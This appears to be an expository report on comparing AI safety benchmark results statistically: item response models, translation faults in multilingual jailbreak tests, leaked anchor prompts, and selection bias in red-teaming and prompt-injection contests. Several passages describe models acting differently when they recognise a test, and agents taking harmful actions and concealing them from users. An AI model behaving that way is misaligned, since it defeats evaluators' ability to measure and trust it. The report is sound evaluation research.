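OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. Its scores had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with those of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. As a result, the scores partly cancel out when the three are averaged. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores makes the average much easier to estimate from a short test (the rank correlation rises from 0.79 to 0.96). But the average then rewards models for refusing harmless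 requests, so it is a good measure of strictness but a poor one of whether a model refuses the right things.

The third factor is doubtful. Some of the statistical criteria support only two factors, and the researchers treat only "at least two" as firmly established. The table's last column suggests another reason for caution, since the three groups of benchmarks coincide with three styles of scoring. AdvBench groups with the other benchmark scored by matching text, even though its plainly harmful requests make HarmBench the expected match. Do-Not-Answer also tests the refusal of harmful requests, yet it groups with TruthfulQA. The three apparent traits may therefore partly reflect differences between the judges. Scoring all the responses with every judge, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did for their five benchmarks, would help to settle this.

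A single number may still be enough for a narrower test, such as one that measures only refusal. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* describes each model by one base level of safety, with an adjustment for each language. This doesn't contradict the three factors, because the test contains only harmful prompts and so can't reveal truthfulness or a trade-off with harmless requests. Two models tested on different scenarios can therefore be compared on a single scale if all the scenarios are harmful requests, but probably not if one developer also tested honesty.

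### Whether a propensity is an ability

Item response models come from tests of ability, where more is always better, but a propensity can be harmful when it is either too strong or too weak. Let θ now stand for strictness, and suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability σ(θ + 1) and answers a harmless one with probability σ(1 − θ). At θ = 0, it responds correctly to 73% of each kind of request. At θ = 3, it refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 12% of harmless ones, so its average across the two kinds falls to 55%.

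Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, built a model for this situation. Each scenario has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and a test-taker does well if its propensity lies between them:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The researchers choose A and adjust a so that success is certain in the middle of the band and has a probability of about a half at either end. If there is no upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula becomes the two-parameter model. This special case describes an ability, because a test-taker can't have too much of one.

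The method was tested on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Twelve language models answered about 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity, under instructions that pushed them toward or away from it to varying degrees. The estimates correlated with the instructions at 0.9 or more for most combinations of model and propensity, though one model's extraversion barely responded to them (0.12).

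The propensity estimates only slightly improved predictions of how models would perform on other tests. The researchers predicted which questions a model would get right on six ordinary benchmarks, first from the abilities each question requires and then from propensities as well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, adding propensities raised the score by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen and by only 0.0015 on familiar ones. None of the four propensities is refusal, deception or cheating, so the method's value for safety comparisons is still untested.

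The way the limits were set is more useful for such comparisons. A language model, GPT-4.1, read each question and set its band using a written rubric, so no reference panel was needed. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of rubrics and scenarios based on the same principle. If the rubrics were accurate, two developers could place their private scenarios on the same scale without sharing them.

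Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that safety tests need something like this. (Konstantinos Voudouris is also a senior author of the 192-model study.) They define a capability as how a system's behaviour changes with the demands of a task, and a propensity as how it changes with the incentives. To measure a propensity to deceive, a tester would first decide which incentives matter, such as a reward for lying or signs that nobody is watching. The tester would then measure these incentives in each scenario before testing any model, vary them, and record how often the model deceives at each level.

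Fitting an item response model only to responses skips these steps. A reader can tell from a difficulty of 2 that many models failed the scenario, but not why they failed or how to write an equally hard one. The estimates also depend on which models are in the panel, although a model's propensity to deceive can't depend on which other models were tested. Freezing the difficulties stops the estimates from changing later, but the original panel still determines the scale.

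Voudouris and colleagues accept that such estimates are "useful for comparison", which is enough for ranking models. Their objection matters more for predicting behaviour under stronger temptations than any in the test. They also admit that nobody yet knows which cues most strongly lead models to deceive. Until a theory explains this, difficulties estimated from other models are a practical substitute.

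### Models that answer untypically

A comparison can also fail because a model behaved differently under test than it usually does. *Person-fit* checks test the pattern of responses for signs of this. For example, suppose a model at θ = 0 is tested on three scenarios of difficulty −2, 0 and 2, all with a = 1. It has a 39% chance of being safe in the two easier scenarios and unsafe in the hardest, but a 0.7% chance of being unsafe in the easiest and safe in the other two. Both patterns have two safe responses, but the second is about 55 times less likely. Over many scenarios, a statistic called l_z compares the likelihood of a model's responses with the likelihood expected at its estimated θ.

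Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 196 HarmBench scenarios. They told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout, only in the harm category where it was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. The last row of the table combines person-fit with a second check, which compares a new estimate of the model's θ from 40 scenarios with its earlier estimate.

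| | Cautious throughout | Cautious in the weakest category | Cautious after a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged by person-fit | 35% | 90% | 97% |
| Change in estimated safety | +1.69 logits (median) | +0.24 to +0.35 logits | +0.24 to +0.35 logits |
| Runs flagged by either check | 94% to 97% | 94% to 97% | 94% to 97% |

Person-fit misses most models that are cautious throughout, because they look just like safer models. Yet this behaviour would distort a comparison most. A rise of 1.69 logits in θ would turn an 80% safe rate into 96% on scenarios with a = 1. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs, but the tester needs to trust that estimate, and a newly released model may not have one.

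A flag is also weak evidence by itself. If five models in 100 were selectively cautious when tested, person-fit would flag nearly all five, along with about ten of the 95 ordinary models, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. A model may also have an unusual pattern simply because its developer trained it differently from the panel. The flag is still useful in that case, because it indicates that a single θ describes the model badly. The experiments used instructions to make models cautious, and a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might vary its responses in ways that are harder to detect.

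The researchers also found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. They sent the TruthfulQA questions to one commercially hosted model again after two months, and its scored responses differed on 33.6% of the questions, far more than they would expect from ordinary variation. Testers who compare a new model with an older model's saved results should therefore rerun some of the old scenarios on the older model first.

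## Harmful requests in ten languages

A scenario is a fair anchor only if it is equally hard for every model tested on it, and versions that seem equivalent may differ in difficulty. MultiJail, a public collection of harmful requests in ten languages, includes a request for help with hot-wiring a car, but the Bengali version is mistranslated and asks how to warm a car up. In one large study, the judge marked 57% of the responses to the Bengali version as unsafe, far more than the models' behaviour on other Bengali requests would predict.

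Test specialists call this *differential item functioning* (DIF), when an item is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal overall standing. A gap between the groups' raw rates doesn't prove DIF, because the groups may differ in overall standing. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, add that a flagged item isn't necessarily unfair. Someone still has to read the item and work out why it is harder for one group.

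### Separating the model, the request and the language

The MultiJail results come from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Max Zhang, Ameen Patel and colleagues at Stanford. The study used 315 requests, each in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. It tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration responded ten times to every request in each language, which produced about 1.9 million responses. The settings barely changed a model's estimated safety, so the effective sample size is closer to 16 models than 61.

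The researchers extended the two-parameter model with terms for language:

P(safe) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)])

| Term | Belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | A model | Base safety, measured in English |
| δ | A model in one language | How much safer the model is in that language than in English (negative if it is less safe) |
| b | A request | Hardness in English |
| γ | A language | Extra difficulty that the language adds to every request |
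| τ | A request in one language | Extra difficulty of that request in that language, beyond b and γ |
| a | A request | Discrimination |

The last difficulty term, τ, is the differential item functioning. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. For example, if θ = 2, b = 0 and a = 1, the model responds safely to the English request 88% of the time. In Swahili, with δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.2, the rate falls to 82%. If the Swahili translation also has a τ of 1.5, the rate falls to 50%.

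When two models answer the same request in the same language, b, γ and τ cancel out of the comparison. If one developer tests in English and another in Swahili, γ and τ do not cancel, even though the requests differ only in language.

### Choosing 40 anchors

As with two models that share no scenarios, the responses alone cannot determine one constant, because adding one logit to every model's δ in Swahili and to the τ of every Swahili request changes no prediction. To tell whether the models are unsafe in Swahili or the translations are hard, analysts need anchors, which here are requests whose τ they can assume is about zero.

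A bad anchor can greatly distort the results. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items and two groups. If the items are safety prompts, three are equally hard for both groups, the fourth is 0.6 logits easier for the second group, and the fifth is 0.8 logits easier. An analyst who picks the fifth as the anchor will overestimate the second group's safety by 0.8 logits, and the three sound prompts will look 0.8 logits harder for that group. The correct analysis and the mistaken one predict exactly the same responses. The median of the five differences would give the right answer, since it is zero, but it would fail if three of the five prompts were faulty in the same direction.

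Zhang, Patel and colleagues began by dropping requests that the models handled safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, because these give little information. For each remaining request, they estimated the difficulty and discrimination separately in English and in each other language. They then calculated *Lord's chi-square*, which measures how far apart two sets of estimates are relative to their uncertainty. For difficulty alone, the formula is

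χ² = (b₁ − b₂)² / (SE₁² + SE₂²)

If a request has a difficulty of 0.5 in English and 1.1 in Thai, each with a standard error of 0.2, χ² is 0.36/0.08 = 4.5. By chance, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the usual test would flag the request. The full statistic also compares discriminations. The researchers averaged it over the nine other languages and kept the 40 requests with the lowest values.

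For the anchors, the researchers used a prior tightly concentrated around zero rather than fixing τ at exactly zero, as many analysts would. This lets an anchor deviate slightly if the data support it. The other 275 requests got a prior that pulls most values of τ towards zero but allows a few to be large. They needed this compromise because a request could be fair in Thai and unfair in Javanese. When the team tried a standard method that removes suspect anchors in repeated rounds, it removed every anchor.

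### Checking the anchors

This selection is circular, because comparing difficulties in two languages requires a common scale, and the anchors are supposed to set that scale. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Anchor Point Selection* that methods for choosing anchors typically assume either that the faults cancel out or that most items are sound. Neither assumption can be tested in advance on real data, nor can anyone check afterwards whether the selection worked. Established examinations have this problem too. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* reports that the anchor questions in a British examination for physicians were somewhat harder for candidates from outside the UK, with an unclear effect on the equating.

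The Stanford team checked its anchors with two older tests that don't need an item response scale. The *Mantel–Haenszel* test sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. Suppose that in one band 40 of 50 English responses to a request are safe, but only 30 of 50 Swahili ones. The odds of a safe response are 4 in English and 1.5 in Swahili, a ratio of 2.7, so the request is about one logit harder in Swahili. The test then pools the ratios from all the bands. The other test uses *logistic regression* to predict each response from the total score, the language and the combination of the two. This lets it also detect *non-uniform* DIF, where the size of the gap between languages depends on how safe the test-taker is.

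The anchors did better than the other candidates, with a median logistic regression statistic of 20.0 against 51.8, but the average anchor still showed non-uniform DIF in three of the nine languages. Faulty requests also partly contaminate the tests themselves because, as Wallin and Huang point out, the tests use the total score as the anchor.

The team also ran a simulation in which they knew which requests were faulty. They generated responses for 61 test-takers, 315 requests and ten languages, and gave some requests a τ, typically about half a logit. They then applied their method and counted how many of the 40 chosen anchors were faulty, averaging over 300 simulated datasets for each condition.

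| Faulty requests in the pool | Faulty anchors if half the faults are in each direction | If faults follow the pattern estimated from the real data | If every fault makes the request harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

When half the requests were faulty and all the faults made them harder, the method did worse than picking anchors at random, which would give 50%. If half the requests are 0.46 logits harder and an analyst lines up the averages, the faulty requests look 0.23 logits too hard and the sound ones 0.23 logits too easy, so the analyst can't tell from the differences which half is sound. The middle column is more reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers estimated that pattern using the same anchors.

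Nobody knows how many MultiJail requests are faulty, but translation can change an item's relative difficulty considerably. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 open models on translated benchmarks. On a mathematics benchmark, some items kept nearly the same difficulty rank in all 11 languages, while the ranks of others varied across almost the whole range. A DIF analysis that corrected for overall differences between languages traced the instability to specific items, not to whole languages. That analysis used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages, so it rests on similar assumptions.

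### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Earlier studies had suggested that models are less safe in languages with little training data. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The researchers found that Grok's failure to understand the other languages could explain less than one percentage point of the difference.

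Bad translations are also an unlikely explanation, because a flawed translation would affect every model that received it, and GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese on the same prompts. The gap between a Grok model and a GPT model therefore depends on the language, so testers should specify the language when they report the gap.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few severe errors had large effects. Among the prompts with the 50 most extreme gaps, native speakers found six serious mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. Some well-translated requests also had large gaps, perhaps because they referred to things like the FBI or American social security numbers. Individual values of τ should be interpreted cautiously because they depend on the choice of English as the reference language. When the team used other reference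 languages, any two lists of the 100 largest gaps had roughly 55 in common.

The model could also predict the safety of responses in a language it had not seen. The researchers left out one language at a time and measured the *AUC*, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen safe response as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The average was 0.875, while guessing would give 0.5 and predicting from each configuration's overall rate alone gave 0.701. The AUC was the same with and without τ, because nobody can estimate a request's gap in a language with no data. The result therefore supports the estimates of general safety and hardness, but it isn't evidence that the τ values are right. The researchers also didn't compare the model with a simple average of each request's results in the other nine languages, which might have done nearly as well.

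### Anchors that favour one model

The equation has no term for a request that is unusually easy for a single model. All models share τ, so it cancels when they answer in the same language. If only one model has seen an anchor in training, its advantage on that anchor doesn't cancel, and its θ absorbs part of the advantage. The same can happen if one model recognises the anchor as a test, or if its developer has patched the model against that prompt.

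Some evidence suggests that exposure to public prompts affects models unequally. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested safety filters, which are models that classify prompts as harmful or harmless. Every filter was less accurate on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 public ones, but the drop ranged from 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8% and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B from 56.2% to 49.7%, so Qwen3Guard led by 35 points on the public prompts but trailed by 16 on the new ones.

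Leaked prompts are only one possible explanation, since the new prompts often disguised the harmful request as business or research, and the new set had only ten harmless prompts while the public set had hundreds. Young says that the results don't prove contamination. In *GuardNet* (2026), a jailbreak detector got a perfect score on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, which is more suggestive of contamination. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models and found that models recalled items from well-known psychological questionnaires and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

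Models also differ in how well they recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The AUC measures how well a model recognises tests when asked, not whether it notices them unprompted or behaves differently as a result.

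*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how different framings of 200 harmful requests changed the behaviour of 35 open models. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response. It fell to 12.2% when the prompt called the situation real, so the models may have been reacting to any sign of seriousness. The largest drop for a single model under either framing was 44.3 percentage points. The models that were best at recognising tests tended to be the least affected by framing, so a high recognition score doesn't necessarily mean more distorted results.

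*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that extends from chat to robot control, checked models' visible reasoning for suspicion that they were being tested. Such suspicion appeared in 19% of single-turn episodes with hazardous tasks, mostly from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That model acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task could both raise suspicion and be easier to refuse. The researchers found no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode the model concluded that it was probably in a test but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

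If a model recognises every test equally well, the anchors are no worse than the other scenarios. The comparison is still valid for behaviour under test, though it may be wrong about behaviour in real use. The anchors are unfair if they are easier to recognise than the private scenarios they link, as famous public prompts may well be.

When a model does better on safety tests after training, it is hard to tell whether the training fixed the behaviour or the model is recognising the tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme (pursue goals covertly). The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so they may have improved partly by recognising the tests.

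### A quarter of the anchors leaked

To see how large the error can be, suppose models E and F are equally safe, and each would respond safely to 70% of 40 equally hard anchors. But ten of the anchors leaked into E's training data, and E now always refuses those.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses expected on 30 sound anchors | 21 | 21 |
| Safe responses expected on 10 leaked anchors | 10 | 7 |
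| Overall rate on the anchors | 77.5% | 70% |
| Log-odds | 1.24 | 0.85 |

E looks 7.5 percentage points, or 0.39 logits, safer than F. This error carries over to the private tests. Suppose each developer also runs its own private scenarios, the two sets are equally hard, and each model is safe in 80% of its own set. Because the anchors make E look safer, the equal rates make E's private test appear 0.39 logits harder than F's. E's 80% then becomes 85.5% when converted to the scale of F's test.

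With one response to each of the 40 anchors, the gap has a standard error of about 0.51 logits, so the false lead of 0.39 logits would be hard to distinguish from chance. If there were 4,000 anchors and a quarter of them had leaked, the false lead would be the same size, but the standard error would be only 0.05 logits.

Repeated attempts can expose the leak. With 20 attempts per anchor, E would refuse all 20 times on a leaked anchor and F about 14 times. On a sound anchor, E would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being safe all 20 times. But this shows only that E behaves differently on two groups of anchors, not which group leaked. If 30 of the 40 anchors had leaked, a rule that keeps the larger group would discard the ten sound ones.

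### Remedies and their costs

Testers can keep the anchor prompts secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided between a public practice set and a private official one. Outsiders can't check secret prompts for mistranslations or harmless requests, so they have to trust whoever runs the test. The prompts also become less secret with use, because those sent to a commercial model normally pass through its provider's servers.

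Rotating the anchors limits the damage from a leak, but testers then have to write new scenarios and run the older models on them. They can't run a model that its developer has withdrawn. Each new set also adds a link to the chain. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.1 logits, a comparison across nine links has a standard error of 0.3 logits.

A tester can drop flagged anchors without adding new scenarios, but needs enough repeated responses to find them. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* notes that methods for cleaning up a set of anchors implicitly assume a reasonably large number of sound items. The tester will also lose some sound anchors. *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* describes a simulation in which none of the shared questions had changed, yet the check flagged around 5% of them, with more false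 alarms in larger samples. At that rate, a tester would lose about two of 40 sound anchors by chance. Dropping ten of the 40 would raise the standard error by about 15%.

A more serious risk is that dropping anchors could remove a real difference. If E is better than F at refusing fraud requests, and a quarter of the anchors concern fraud, those anchors may look like leaked ones. Testers can write new fraud scenarios and see whether E's lead persists. If it does, the anchors were probably sound. If it disappears, E had probably learned the old prompts.

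New prompts won't help if the model also recognises them as tests. Nayan and colleagues recommend pairing each test-like prompt with a version that resembles real use. This doubles the number of runs, and someone has to check that both versions contain the same request.

Whichever remedy they choose, testers can report the comparison both with all the anchors and without the flagged ones. For E and F, the expected gap would be 0.39 logits with all the anchors and zero without the flagged ones, so readers would see that E's lead depends entirely on ten prompts. This takes almost no extra work, but it leaves the comparison unresolved until someone finds out why those prompts were different. Testers should also set the flagging rule before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose one that favours their own model.

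## Attack prompts searched for separately against each model

Red teaming makes the attacked model look less safe than it is, whereas a leaked anchor makes a model look safer. Attackers try many prompts on one model and save only those that work. The saved prompts are therefore a record of that model's failures, and a test that uses them to compare it with another model is biased against it.

### Luck and lasting weaknesses

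Suppose models G and H are equally safe, and every attack prompt has a 10% chance of breaking either one on each attempt. An attacker tries 1,000 prompts once each on G and saves the 100 that work. When a tester runs those 100 prompts on H, about 10 work, so G's recorded failure rate is 100% and H's is 10%. The gap disappears if the tester also reruns the prompts on G, because only about 10 will work again. A model's failure rate should therefore never include the attempts used to select the prompts.

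Real models also have lasting weaknesses, which are prompts that work on them nearly every time. Suppose 5% of prompts always break G, and each of the others breaks it about 5.3% of the time, so the average is still 10%. H has the same proportions, but a different and unrelated 5% of prompts always break it. The attacker tries 10,000 prompts on G and saves the 1,000 that work. About 500 of these always work, and the other 500 worked by chance.

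| How testers count | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Original attempts for G, first attempts for H | 100% | 10% |
| Fresh attempts on both models | 53% | 10% |
| Fresh attempts, if both models have the same lasting weaknesses | 53% | 53% |
| Fresh attempts, using only prompts that worked on G twice | 95% | 10% |

Fresh attempts reduce the gap from 90 points to 43. The remaining gap comes from G's lasting weaknesses. These are real, but H has just as many, and nobody searched for them.

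To see what the remaining gap depends on, let p_G and p_H be a prompt's chances of breaking each model on one attempt, and let both average m over all the prompts that the attacker tried. A prompt gets into the collection with probability p_G. On fresh attempts, G's rate is therefore the average of p_G² divided by m, and H's is the average of p_G·p_H divided by m. The difference is

gap = [Var(p_G) − Cov(p_G, p_H)] / m

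If only luck is involved, p_G is the same for every prompt and both terms are zero. If the models share all their weaknesses, the terms are equal and cancel. The remaining gap comes from weaknesses that G has and H doesn't.

Anyone who builds a benchmark from successful attacks risks widening the gap between models by including only attacks that work reliably. In the last row of the table, this check increases the gap from 43 points to 85, because it removes the lucky prompts and leaves a higher concentration of prompts that exploit G's own weaknesses.

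### Contests with thousands of attackers

Public contests collect attacks on a large scale. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran one with UK AISI as its main sponsor. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models, which were acting as agents in 44 scenarios, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes. Participants saw the models only under code names. Gray Swan (2025) published the number of successful breaks for each model as a share of its chats. Five of the 22 results were:

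| Model | Chats | Breaks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

The attempts on each model were not alike, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the prizes influenced their choices. Some prizes were for unique breaks (the top five participants tied on 924 each), so participants had little reason to repeat a success. If the attempts had been alike, the unequal numbers of chats would matter little, since fewer chats would only make a model's rate less precise.

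This can change a rate a lot. Suppose an attempt breaks a model half the time in one scenario and 1% of the time in another. If attackers split their attempts equally, the model's rate is 25.5%. If they keep trying each scenario until it breaks and then move on, they need on average two attempts for the first and 100 for the second. That is two breaks in 102 attempts, or about 2%. Something similar seems to have happened between models in the contest. The four models with the lowest rates received between 98,000 and 119,000 chats each, and the four with the highest received between 57,000 and 76,000.

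A model's measured attack success rate also depends on the mix of attacks. The paper gives average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks, which participants typed into the chat, and 27.1% for indirect attacks, which they hid in material that the agent read. (The overall average, 12.7%, is higher than any model's rate on the leaderboard, so the two must be calculated differently.) At these rates, against the same model, attackers who used indirect attacks a fifth of the time would succeed in 10% of attempts, and those who used them half the time would succeed in 16%. According to the paper, o3's late entry may also have inflated its rate, presumably because participants already knew what worked on other models.

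A rate per attempt therefore depends on both the model and the people who attacked it. The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by 0.14 points, which is nearly three standard errors if every chat is independent, but a slight difference in who attacked which version could produce a gap of that size. Llama 3.3's rate is more than four times that of either version, which is much harder to explain by a difference in attackers.

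*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent also had to hide this from the user in its final message. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

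The organisers gave each participant a different set of code names, so the model that appeared by default was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to a model's rate. The researchers conclude that the differences in rate reflect the models. These facts are decent evidence that unequal attention didn't cause the differences, but they reveal little about who the attackers were. The researchers add that a few skilled participants probably influenced the results disproportionately.

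The scenarios also differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% in scenarios where the agent operated a computer through screenshots, and 8.9% in those where it called software tools. Three of the other models couldn't process images, so they weren't tested on the computer scenarios. Without these scenarios, Gemini would still have had the highest rate, but by a much smaller margin. Despite such problems, Gray Swan ranked models by breaks per attempt in its November 2026 contest.

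### Replaying one pool of attacks

One solution is to pool the attacks found on all the models and test every model on the whole pool. It then no longer matters that different people attacked different models. The organisers of the 2025 contest sampled up to five successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in total, and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest.

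A weaker selection effect remains. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks succeed most often on the model they were found on. They also tend to transfer between related models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model from the contest is therefore tested on some attacks that were selected against it, while a model that wasn't in the contest is not.

This matters less if every model contributes equally to the pool. With 22 models, 44 scenarios and five attacks for each combination, the maximum was 4,840 attacks, so nearly every combination reached five. The attacks found against any one model make up about one in 22 of the pool. Even if they worked 43 percentage points more often on that model than on an equally safe one, as in the example of G and H, its overall rate would rise by only about two points. Attacks found against closely related models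 could raise it further.

The pool from the later contest was less balanced. Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine attacks per combination, for a total of 2,679, but only 44 came from Claude Opus 4.5 because few attacks had broken it. They ran each attack once on every model that could take the scenario, including the model it came from. Many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally broken, as expected given the role of luck in the first example. The Claude and GPT models were among those with the higher repeat rates, at 50% or more.

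When the whole pool was replayed, Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the time and Qwen3 VL failed 53% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but in the replay it failed 45% of the time, slightly less often than Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

How often an attack works on other models depends heavily on which model it was found on. The 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar asymmetry. On average, attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 carried over to other models 82.5% of the time, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1.

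Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. However, the Rasch model would produce the asymmetry even if attacks differed only in difficulty. If a robust model has θ = 4 and a weak one has θ = 1, an attack of difficulty 4 breaks the robust model 50% of the time and the weak one 95% of the time. An attack of difficulty 1 breaks the weak model 50% of the time and the robust one 5% of the time.

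But the Rasch model also predicts that attacks found on a robust model should work even better on weaker models. In the 2025 contest, they generally worked best on the model they were found on. Difficulty can't fully explain this, so models must have some weaknesses of their own.

A robust model looks safer than it is when most of the attacks in the pool were found on weak models. On the full pool, Qwen3 VL failed about 21 times as often as Opus 4.5. If the pool held only the 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5, Opus 4.5 would fail at least half the time and nearly all of its lead would disappear. To compare two models fairly, testers can leave out attacks found on either of them or on closely related models, and give each remaining source equal weight. This needs no new runs, because the data already include each attack's source.

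Another drawback of old attacks is that Gray Swan gave the sponsoring AI companies the full set from the 2025 contest so that they could test their next models. Those models may have learned to refuse these particular attacks, in which case the pool has the same problem as leaked anchors.

A replay also can't show how a model would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it. Real attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. *CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, replayed attacks from another contest on the open model gpt-oss. In one part of that test, only 105 of 1,537 attacks worked even without the defence. The paper cautions that people had developed the attacks against other models, so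 a low success rate on replay doesn't show that the defence would survive a live attack.

### Prompts that a model handles safely half the time

Testers who want to compare a new model with older ones seem to face a choice between old attacks, which may be too easy for it, and new attacks found on that model, which are biased against it. Wang and colleagues propose a way around this, called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It searches for new prompts on each model but uses other models to measure how difficult those prompts are. They applied it separately to the refusal of harmful requests, wrongful refusal of harmless ones, instruction following and resistance to sycophancy. For refusal, it works as follows:

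1. A program generates 500 prompts by combining plain harmful requests with up to three techniques from a published list of 397 ways to make a request harder to refuse.
2. Nine reference models respond to the prompts, with 40 attempts by each model at each prompt. (To save effort, the program drops a prompt after 14 attempts if every model's results on it have been all safe or all unsafe.)
3. The researchers keep a prompt if at least one reference model responded safely in 20% to 80% of attempts. This left 293 prompts. They fit the Rasch model to the results and freeze the prompts' difficulties, which makes these prompts the anchor bank.
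4. A new model takes an adaptive test from this bank, starting with five prompts of varied difficulty. If its estimated safety stays within the reference models' range or close to it, the test ends once the estimate is stable.
5. If the estimate falls well outside the range, the program searches for about 50 new prompts that the model handles safely roughly half the time.
6. The nine reference models respond to the new prompts, and their results alone determine the new difficulties. The researchers then estimate the new model's safety again, with all the difficulties frozen.

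The search in the fifth step differs from ordinary red teaming in what it rewards. If the model responds safely to a prompt with frequency p, the prompt earns a reward of

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

A prompt gets a reward of 1 if the model handles it safely half the time, 0.4 if the model handles it safely 80% of the time, and 0 if the model always or never handles it safely. The program favours requests and techniques that have received high rewards. It tends to add techniques when prompts are too easy for the model and remove them when prompts are too hard.

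As in other adaptive tests, the percentages can't be compared directly, because every model should score about 50% on its own new prompts. The reference models link the sets of prompts, just as a third model can link two separate tests. If the reference models respond safely less often to model A's new prompts than to model B's, model A is safer.

This deals with the selection effect better than replay does. The search chooses prompts based on the new model's responses, but the method doesn't use those responses to set the difficulties. Forty attempts per prompt also leave much less room for luck than one successful attempt in a contest. The method can still make the new model look less safe than it is. If the search finds prompts that only this model handles badly, the method will treat them as easy because the reference models handle them well.

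### How well the estimates agreed

The researchers first ran the search on each of the nine reference models to see whether safer models would get harder prompts. In the four categories, the rank correlation between a model's standing and the average difficulty of its prompts was 0.90 to 0.97. The target model's own responses had helped to set those difficulties, which could have inflated the correlations. Without those responses, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.97. Refusal had the lowest correlation both times, and it fell to 0.68 when the researchers also dropped the models at the top and bottom of the ranking. That figure is very uncertain because only seven models were left.

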